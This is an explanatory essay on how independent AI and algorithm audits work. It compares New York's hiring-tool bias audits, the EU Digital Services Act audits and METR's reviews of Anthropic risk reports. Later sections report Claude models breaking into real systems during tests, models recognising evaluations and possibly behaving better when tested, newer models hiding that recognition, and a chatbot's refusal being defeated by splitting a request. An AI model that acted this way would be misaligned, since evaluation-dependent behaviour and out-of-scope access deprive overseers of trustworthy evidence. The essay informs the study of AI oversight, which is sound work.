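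Reputation probably restrains auditors, but who pays them still matters. Reputation is likely to restrain AI auditors less than it restrains rating agencies, because investors eventually learn whether a borrower defaulted, while an AI auditor's mistakes are easier to hide.

Changing who pays can also change the source of the bias without removing it. Fazeli (2022), in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, argues that regulation can lead to inflated ratings even when investors pay for them. For example, an investor allowed to buy only highly rated bonds may want a generous rating as much as the borrower does. Fear of blame can cause the opposite problem. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found lower ratings and more false warnings, but no improvement in accuracy, after the United States tightened its rules on rating agencies in 2010. An AI auditor punished only for missing dangers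 might similarly report dangers that don't exist.

### Facts that a second auditor can check

The Gujarat rechecks worked because a second team could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with a legal limit. An inspector can recheck some AI audits in nearly the same way. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool shortlisted 35% of women, an inspector with the same records can repeat the calculation in an afternoon. An inspector can also rerun a set of questions about pathogens if the developer has kept the tested version of the model.

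A judgement about catastrophic risk is harder to check. Suppose two auditors agree that a model answered 12 of 100 dangerous questions. One concludes that the safeguards are adequate, because an attacker would still need a laboratory and years of training. The other thinks those 12 answers remove the hardest step. A third auditor could add another opinion, but not a measurement that would settle the disagreement. Brundage and colleagues also point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, so few people could recheck the judgement.

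This makes the accuracy bonus especially hard to copy. In Gujarat the bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with a physical measurement. If a regulator paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second expert, the auditors would learn to guess what that expert thought, and one who reported a correct but unpopular concern would lose money. American financial regulators had a similar problem after 2008, when Congress asked them to find an alternative to letting borrowers choose and pay their own rating agencies. One proposal was to have an independent commission choose the agencies, but it stalled, partly because nobody could agree on how to measure an agency's performance without encouraging agencies to copy one another or game the measure.

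In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates two jobs that writers on AI auditing often combine. Some assessors generate facts, for example by attacking a model's safeguards and counting how often they fail. Others analyse evidence that mostly comes from the developer. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills are very different. The distinction affects which of the Gujarat reforms could apply. A regulator could recheck the facts that assessors generate and pay for accuracy. For analysis of the developer's evidence, it could assign the assessor and fix the fee, which would remove a reason to be lenient, but it would have nothing like the chimney reading to check whether assessors were still lenient.

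### Dependence on a developer's goodwill

Some of the best-known AI assessors are non-profits that could work without a developer's fee but still need its cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative, which in practice means the developer decides both. Assessors who test without an invitation avoid this dependence but risk losing their accounts.

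A commenter on Buck's post compared the assessor to someone whose sibling confides in them. If the sibling does something terrible, telling the parents ends the confidences, but keeping quiet makes the listener complicit. An assessor who publishes a harsh report may likewise lose access to the next model. This pressure is harder to recognise than a bribe because the assessor may have a decent motive for staying quiet, which is to keep access that could help prevent a worse problem later.

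Buck agreed that the tension was concerning but replied that Redwood is mostly not in this position. It depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. This is a reasonable answer for Redwood, which has other work, but an organisation that mainly tests models before their release could much less easily give it.

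Developers can also influence assessors who have no relationship with them. Buck writes that when a company reveals little, any outside assessor must either give it a bad score for secrecy or make a best guess. Guessing rewards companies that hide poor results, but a bad score may be wrong, and people inside the company will know if it is. When the rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because it had disclosed so little, some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible.

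Readers have the least protection when an assessor sees private evidence and publishes only a conclusion. If the assessor reports that the risk is low, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was reassuring or the assessor wanted to be invited back. Paying assessors from a common fund would not change this. A legal right of access would help more, because the developer could not withdraw access after an unfavorable report.

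### Separate firms with the same blind spots

An honest auditor can still miss what the developer missed. This risk depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes, and readers can learn little about it from knowing who owns or pays the auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard piece of probability to the problem. Let pA be the chance that the developer's own review misses a fault, and pB the chance that the auditor misses it. The correlation between their misses, written ρ (rho), is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if two equally good reviewers always miss the same faults. Then:

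chance that both miss = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If ρ is 0, the share that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, which raises the share to 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the developer misses 100 in either case. An auditor whose misses are uncorrelated with the developer's finds 90 of those. An auditor with a ρ of 0.5 finds only 45, although it is equally skilled and its contract may be just as strict.

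The correlation is a particular concern when auditors use AI. If the auditor's model belongs to the same family as the model under audit, a trick that deceives one may well deceive the other. Using more models helps only to a limited extent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more information than two independent ones.

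They also compare an outside firm that uses the developer's own model family with an in-house team that uses different models and an automatic checker. Both have records that the company cannot secretly alter. For the kinds of fault each is worst at catching, the outside firm finds and reports 8.9% of the faults the developer missed, and the in-house team 51.6%.

These figures follow from assumptions, not measurements of real audits. One assumption is that the in-house team reports 60% of what it finds and the outside firm 90%. The outside firm would do better only if the team reported about one finding in ten or fewer. That margin may not be safe, given how the Gujarat auditors behaved when plants chose and paid them. The result also depends on how much the team's models differ. Under a less favourable assumption about that difference, the team's figure falls to 30.6%.

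Human auditors can share blind spots too. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A regulator that copied the Gujarat rechecks for AI would face this problem if its inspectors used the same test questions as the auditor. The inspectors would catch an auditor who had invented the answers, but they would miss the model's failures on questions that neither had thought to ask.

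## What required audits have shown in New York and the European Union

A law can make companies pay for audits without ensuring that anyone examines the companies properly. Factories in Gujarat had to buy an audit every year, but their auditors largely made up the results until someone began checking them. New York City now requires bias audits of some hiring software, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws describe the auditor as independent, but the audited company hires the auditor, so in the strict sense these are second-party audits.

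### Who needs a bias audit in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The employer that uses a tool is responsible for complying, because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit, and employers may rely on it if they contributed their own data or have never used the tool before.

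The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a CV-ranking program's score 60% of the weight in its decisions would therefore need an audit, while one that gives the same program's score 40% and a recruiter's rating 45% would not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

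The rules require an independent auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement. They disqualify anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. This prevents the most obvious cases of auditors reviewing their own work. But the definition does not mention selling the employer other services, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

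The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website but can keep the full report private. The summary must include the date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and results for each group. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, though it does not have to offer them another way to apply.

### How the impact ratio works

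The main figure in a New York bias audit compares each group with the group that does best:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. This is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the 0.67 ratio and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

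Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Black women. The pymetrics auditors had agreed to ignore such combinations. Auditors do not have to test for bias by age or disability, and they may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Some tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

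The City of New York's example of how to do the audit uses an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. The groups are very small, with only 12 Asian women. The auditor in the example does not have to ask whether "culture fit" predicts good work, which Sloane thinks an audit should ask first.

### What missing audits can prove

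Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices from 391 employers as a keen job applicant might. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. Such an employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

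The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law changed this employer's practice, but nobody knows whether the people who now read those applications are fairer than the software was.

The missing audits are better evidence that the law fails to inform applicants. The students had training and half an hour per employer, and they still found the search frustrating. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports turned out to be audit reports. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email, but an applicant deciding whether to apply would not see those either.

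There is also some evidence that employers hide bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate this rule, so the fairness of the tools may not explain the small number. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

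Employers have a clear motive to hide such results. The city's fines reach $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.67 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The law requires disclosure but sets no pass mark, so hiding a bad result can cost an employer less than publishing it.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every New York bias audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside New York's law.

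In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. It is also evidence against the strongest version of the critique, that a company that pays for an audit always gets a clean result. Some employers did publish low ratios, and a fixed formula gives an auditor less room to soften them.

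Auditors still have considerable discretion over which data to use. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose the example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. If the tool advanced all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

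Employers without enough real data may use test data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors invented applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be much the same for men and women however biased the real tool is, so an audit based on them cannot detect that bias.

Auditors applied the impact ratio formula differently because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1.

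Some auditors also added verdicts that the law does not require. One stated whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may have withheld the failures, and readers cannot tell which from the published reports.

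### What the auditors said

For the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole trade. Most interviewees liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well.

They blamed much of this on the definition of a covered tool. Interviewees familiar with the drafting of the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. In the public comments, campaigners often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, which they said would let employers exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry groups had wanted.

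The interviewees sold four services: preparing companies for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix the problems, and certifying that another auditor had done the work properly. Several combined these services. Two who prepared companies for audits refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should not give advice. They also found the wider advisory work more lucrative than a yearly audit. Another interviewee wanted looser rules on independence, since clients needed help with their data before anyone could audit it well.

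Carrier objects to this mixture of quality assurance and audit, and the city's definition of independence does little to prevent it. Some employers went further and had another department of their own do the audit, on the grounds that the department was independent. Under the final rules, an employer's own employees cannot serve as the independent auditor.

Auditors also struggled to get data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor, and said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that made a tool look excellent. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. The city forbids auditors to use guessed data, but interviewees said the practice continued.

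The law had some benefits inside companies. Clients sometimes came to accept an unwelcome result after first insisting it must be a mistake. One auditor said the work had produced a single document describing a company's AI systems, which gave other staff a basis for discussing how the company used them. These improvements in quality assurance are worthwhile, but applicants cannot see them.

### How the city enforced the law

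New York City relied on complaints to find violations of its audit law. This approach was poorly suited to the law because applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they do not know that a tool scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. The Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

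The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. Three-quarters of these calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

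Nobody has proved these potential violations, but uncertainty about which employers the law covers cannot explain the difference, because both teams looked at the same documents. The Gujarat rechecks revealed a similar discrepancy, though here the careless examiner was a public body with no fee to lose. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

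### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services must be audited under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it has met its obligations under the Act. In the first round, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations. These include procedural obligations, such as handling reports of illegal content, and a requirement to assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections and fundamental rights.

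One purpose of the audits is to check what platforms report about themselves. Zornetta (2026) writes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that doubts about the reliability of platforms' data had led to sustained calls for a way to verify it.

The EU's independence rules are stricter than New York's. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters, such as consulting or content moderation, in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

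If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make them or why it will not, and it must publish this report within three months of receiving the audit. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. Facebook's civil rights auditors had no such legal backing for their recommendations in 2020.

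Three large accounting firms, KPMG, Deloitte and EY, did almost all the work in the first round. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments and Audits* notes that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. The two exceptions were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia and was also one of the most common auditors in New York.

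### What the European auditors concluded

Under the Digital Services Act, auditors give a separate conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative for each obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG reported that 18 of the 19 services in the first round received negative opinions, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies Wikipedia as the exception.

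| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 18 | 19 |
| Other overall opinions | Wikipedia avoided a negative one | Stripchat, positive; Snapchat, positive with comments |
| Separate conclusions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG counted Facebook and Instagram separately in its tally of overall opinions for the second round. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX also had to be audited that year but had not published reports by December 2025.

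The overall opinions sound harsher than they are, because a platform that meets 94 of 100 obligations still receives a negative opinion, whether the other six concern missing paperwork or the safety of children. Readers have to look at the separate conclusions on each obligation to learn how serious the failures are.

KPMG describes the fall in negative conclusions as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed some of the faults that auditors found, but the second round included four services not audited before, and X had changed its auditor. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

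*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes FTI, which carried out X's first audit, as more willing to criticise than the other auditors, including on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. Albert thinks X did this instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. One case cannot show how common this is, and a company may have other reasons to change auditors. But every other auditor can see that X replaced the firm that was most critical of its client. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 as a result of its own investigation, which had begun before FTI's report.

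Auditors can also decline to reach a conclusion. Article 37(5) allows them to leave out part of an audit if they explain why they could not audit it, and KPMG says that the Commission's investigations continued to constrain overall conclusions in the second round. Auditors have good reasons to be cautious, since the Commission may contradict a finding of compliance a few months later, and a finding of violation gives the Commission evidence against the auditor's own client. But when auditors stay silent about matters under investigation, the public gets no independent opinion on some of the most serious allegations.

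### How the law favours large accounting firms

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, published before the first reports came out, examined who was likely to win this work and what they would do with it. It sketched three possible futures: large accounting firms might take over the market, specialist start-ups might take it over, or universities and non-profits might develop audits that did not depend on the platforms' money. The first round of audits looked much more like the accounting-firm future, since three such firms audited 17 of the 19 services.

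The paper traces this advantage partly to the law's wording. Auditors must give their opinions with a "reasonable level of assurance", an accountancy term that means less than certainty. Large accounting firms helped to define the term and have used it for decades, while researchers with a clever way to test a recommendation algorithm may not know how to meet the standard. Google warned that auditors would apply the standard inconsistently, and Booking.com argued that other industries generally reserve it for highly quantitative subjects. The Act also requires proven expertise in risk management, which the large firms can easily show.

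Accountants have benefited from a law of this kind before. Founders of the firms that became Deloitte and PwC helped write Britain's Regulation of Railways Act of 1868. The Act required railways to keep accounts in a form the two firms specialised in, and both became major railway auditors.

Large firms are not necessarily worse at the job, but the paper warns that they prefer standard procedures they can repeat for every client. Nobody has a standard procedure for deciding whether a recommendation algorithm damages elections, and an auditor that finds such a question too difficult can use Article 37(5) to avoid it. The public would then learn a lot about the platform's complaint forms and very little about its influence over voters.

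The audited company also drafts the benchmarks for its own audit. A platform that must deal promptly with reports of illegal content might define "promptly" as within three days, and the auditor would check whether it met that target. An auditor who thought three days was too slow could suggest a better benchmark for the future, but under the rules the conclusion would normally be "positive with comments" rather than negative. Over several years, the platform and its auditor could settle on benchmarks that suit them both.

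These benchmarks are at least public now, so a campaigner who thinks three days is too long can challenge that figure. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the first round of audits but counts the benchmarks among the few useful things they disclosed.

The paper also asked whether PwC or EY would think carefully before publishing a negative report on Google's or Meta's algorithms. The first-round results are somewhat reassuring, because the accounting firms gave negative opinions to all 17 services they audited. However, the totals would look the same if a firm were strict about minor obligations and lenient about the ones that would cost its client most.

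### Which criticisms the two laws support

The two laws produced quite different evidence about the main criticisms of paid audits.

| Criticism | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with something to hide avoid audits | Supported, since employers decide whether they are covered | Weakened, since the Commission decides and all 19 services published in the first round |
| Companies hide bad results | Supported by auditors' accounts of unpublished reports | Weakened, since most published opinions were negative |
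| Companies replace strict auditors | Little sign of it among the few employers with audits from both years | Supported by one case, X |
| Audits ask too narrow a question | Supported, since the law requires only selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Partly supported, since the scope is broad but auditors can leave out hard questions |
| Nothing happens after a bad result | Largely supported, since the law requires no repair | Weakened on paper, though X's response raises doubts |

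Much of the difference comes from who decides which companies need an audit. The Commission has a list of about two dozen famous companies and can see at once that Temu has not published a report. New York has thousands of employers, and outsiders mostly cannot see their use of hiring software. Copying the European approach there would be difficult, but the city could remove much of the employers' discretion. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public collection of audits, which would make it harder for an employer to take down a bad one unnoticed.

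New York's law is better in one respect because its fixed formula makes results easier to check. Anyone who knows that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced can calculate the ratio of 0.67 and notice if the auditor reported something else. A "positive" conclusion in a European report is harder to check because the reader must find the platform's benchmark, decide whether it is a fair interpretation of the law, and trust the auditor about evidence that is mostly confidential.

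## What auditors must see and publish

Readers can reasonably trust an auditor's conclusion about confidential evidence only if the auditor saw enough to reach it and was free to publish it. Both conditions are hard to meet for the most capable AI models, because the developer controls the model, the records and the staff who could explain them.

### What each kind of access can reveal

The imaginary chatbot described earlier refuses to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen, but gives the answers if a user splits the request into innocent-looking questions.

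An auditor with query access sends the chatbot questions and reads the answers, as any customer can. The auditor will find the fault if they think to split the request, but otherwise the chatbot will pass the audit.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can examine its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the calculations it performs while answering. Software can use these to search for wordings that defeat the safeguards, which is more thorough than relying on the auditor to think of them. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to stop refusing requests. If the copy then explains how to make a pathogen, the original model already had that knowledge.

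Neither method would reveal that the developer's red team had found the fault months earlier and that a manager had accepted the risk. The auditor needs documents and interviews to learn that. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the interviews matter most. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

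Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that query access limits auditors to the inputs they happen to try and makes it hard to tell why a system fails. Access to the system's internals would allow stronger attacks, and documentation of the training data and the developer's own tests would help auditors target likely weak points. Developers could protect their secrets by having auditors work through a restricted connection or on the company's premises.

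O'Neil's defence of testing from the outside still holds for products such as hiring tools, whose results an auditor can count. But nobody can ask a chatbot every possible question, so a set of answers without faults is much weaker evidence.

### What outsiders saw in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. METR's work with Anthropic is one of the better documented exceptions. In an early pilot, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and got further evidence in writing and in conversation.

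Access did not grow steadily after that.

| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic provided | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Spring: review of a risk report's section on automated research | An unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Veto or redact it |
| September: evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of queries | Review and edit it |
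| October: review of a later risk report's section on misaligned models | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact it |
| November: assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | An unpublished version of the later report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called it relatively lightweight and explained that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced a new policy on access.

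Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out that policy on 15 October. Under it, a METR team received "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools.

Auditors with desks inside the company get the access to people that Chiodo wants, but he also worries that those who go to Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditing organisation could reduce this risk by having colleagues who never worked in the building check the auditors' conclusions.

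Preparing records for an outsider can expose a fault before the outsider reads them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling files for METR then found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic went on to search about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An auditor with query access would have had no reason to ask for the files that led to this discovery.

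### A review that accepted the conclusion but not the evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model was too capable for most of the company's automated tests of this ability, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

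METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey form and correspondence with Anthropic. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%. The form also told employees that the survey would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

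Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

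METR also objected that the report had not addressed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction. This objection did not depend on confidential evidence.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its reviewers relied on METR's own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR (2026), summarising the original review, said the reviewers would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if they had had only the risk report. Their reliance on public use is a serious limitation, because a model still awaiting release has no such record.

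METR graded the reasoning, the presentation of evidence and the conclusion separately, so readers could see that it accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument. A single pass or fail would have hidden this. METR also published two versions of the review, so readers can see what Anthropic's response changed. The original criticised the miscounted answer, and the second left that criticism out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

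### What Anthropic removed in November

For the November assessment, METR could examine far more material, but its readers could check less. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

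METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

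METR published an unwelcome opinion despite the right to redact, but the redactions kept readers from judging whether METR or Anthropic was right about the threshold. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it. A second outside opinion would be most useful for this kind of evidence, but nobody can give one without access to it.

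### Why a passed test is weak evidence

An auditor who has only test results faces two difficulties with the most capable models. The first is that the tests may be too easy. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed evidence beyond these tasks to reach that view.

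The second difficulty is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. According to the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own report on the model. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test was connected to something the model chose to do. They found such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema complains that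 Anthropic published almost nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests and sees misconduct in three. In 43 of the others, the model's awareness of the test influenced a choice. If the model behaved well in those 43 only because it suspected a test, it would otherwise have misbehaved in 46 of the 100 tests. If the awareness affected only trivial choices, the true figure is still three. The auditor cannot tell from the test results which figure is closer to the truth.

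Models may also respond to who the auditor is. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, an auditor can't assume the model was unaware of being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the British institute's post, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

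To deal with test awareness, Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use will not reveal problems that have yet to occur. An audit needs both tests, which can create rare and dangerous situations, and records of real use, which can show whether the model behaves the same way outside tests. Only the developer has most of those records, so test awareness strengthens the case for giving auditors access to more than the model itself.

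Even with deep access, an auditor may ask the wrong question. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen and two co-authors warn that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center's accompanying survey of policy proposals, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that even skilled assessors find it notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what they intend to measure.

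### How much of the report to publish

Developers give three main reasons for keeping parts of an audit secret. A description of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, details of a company's security could help a thief, and figures on computing power or training methods could help a competitor. Anthropic treats helping competitors as a safety concern as well as a commercial one, arguing that its information could speed up other developers.

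Critics object to the developer deciding which details are too dangerous to publish, though they do not deny that some are. Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but kept the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Chiodo thought a company that begins by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

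The choice is wider than publishing everything or nothing.

| Form of publication | What the public can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The methods, evidence and conclusion | It may reveal attacks, test questions or trade secrets |
| Summary | The conclusion and whatever evidence the writer selected | Readers cannot tell what is missing |
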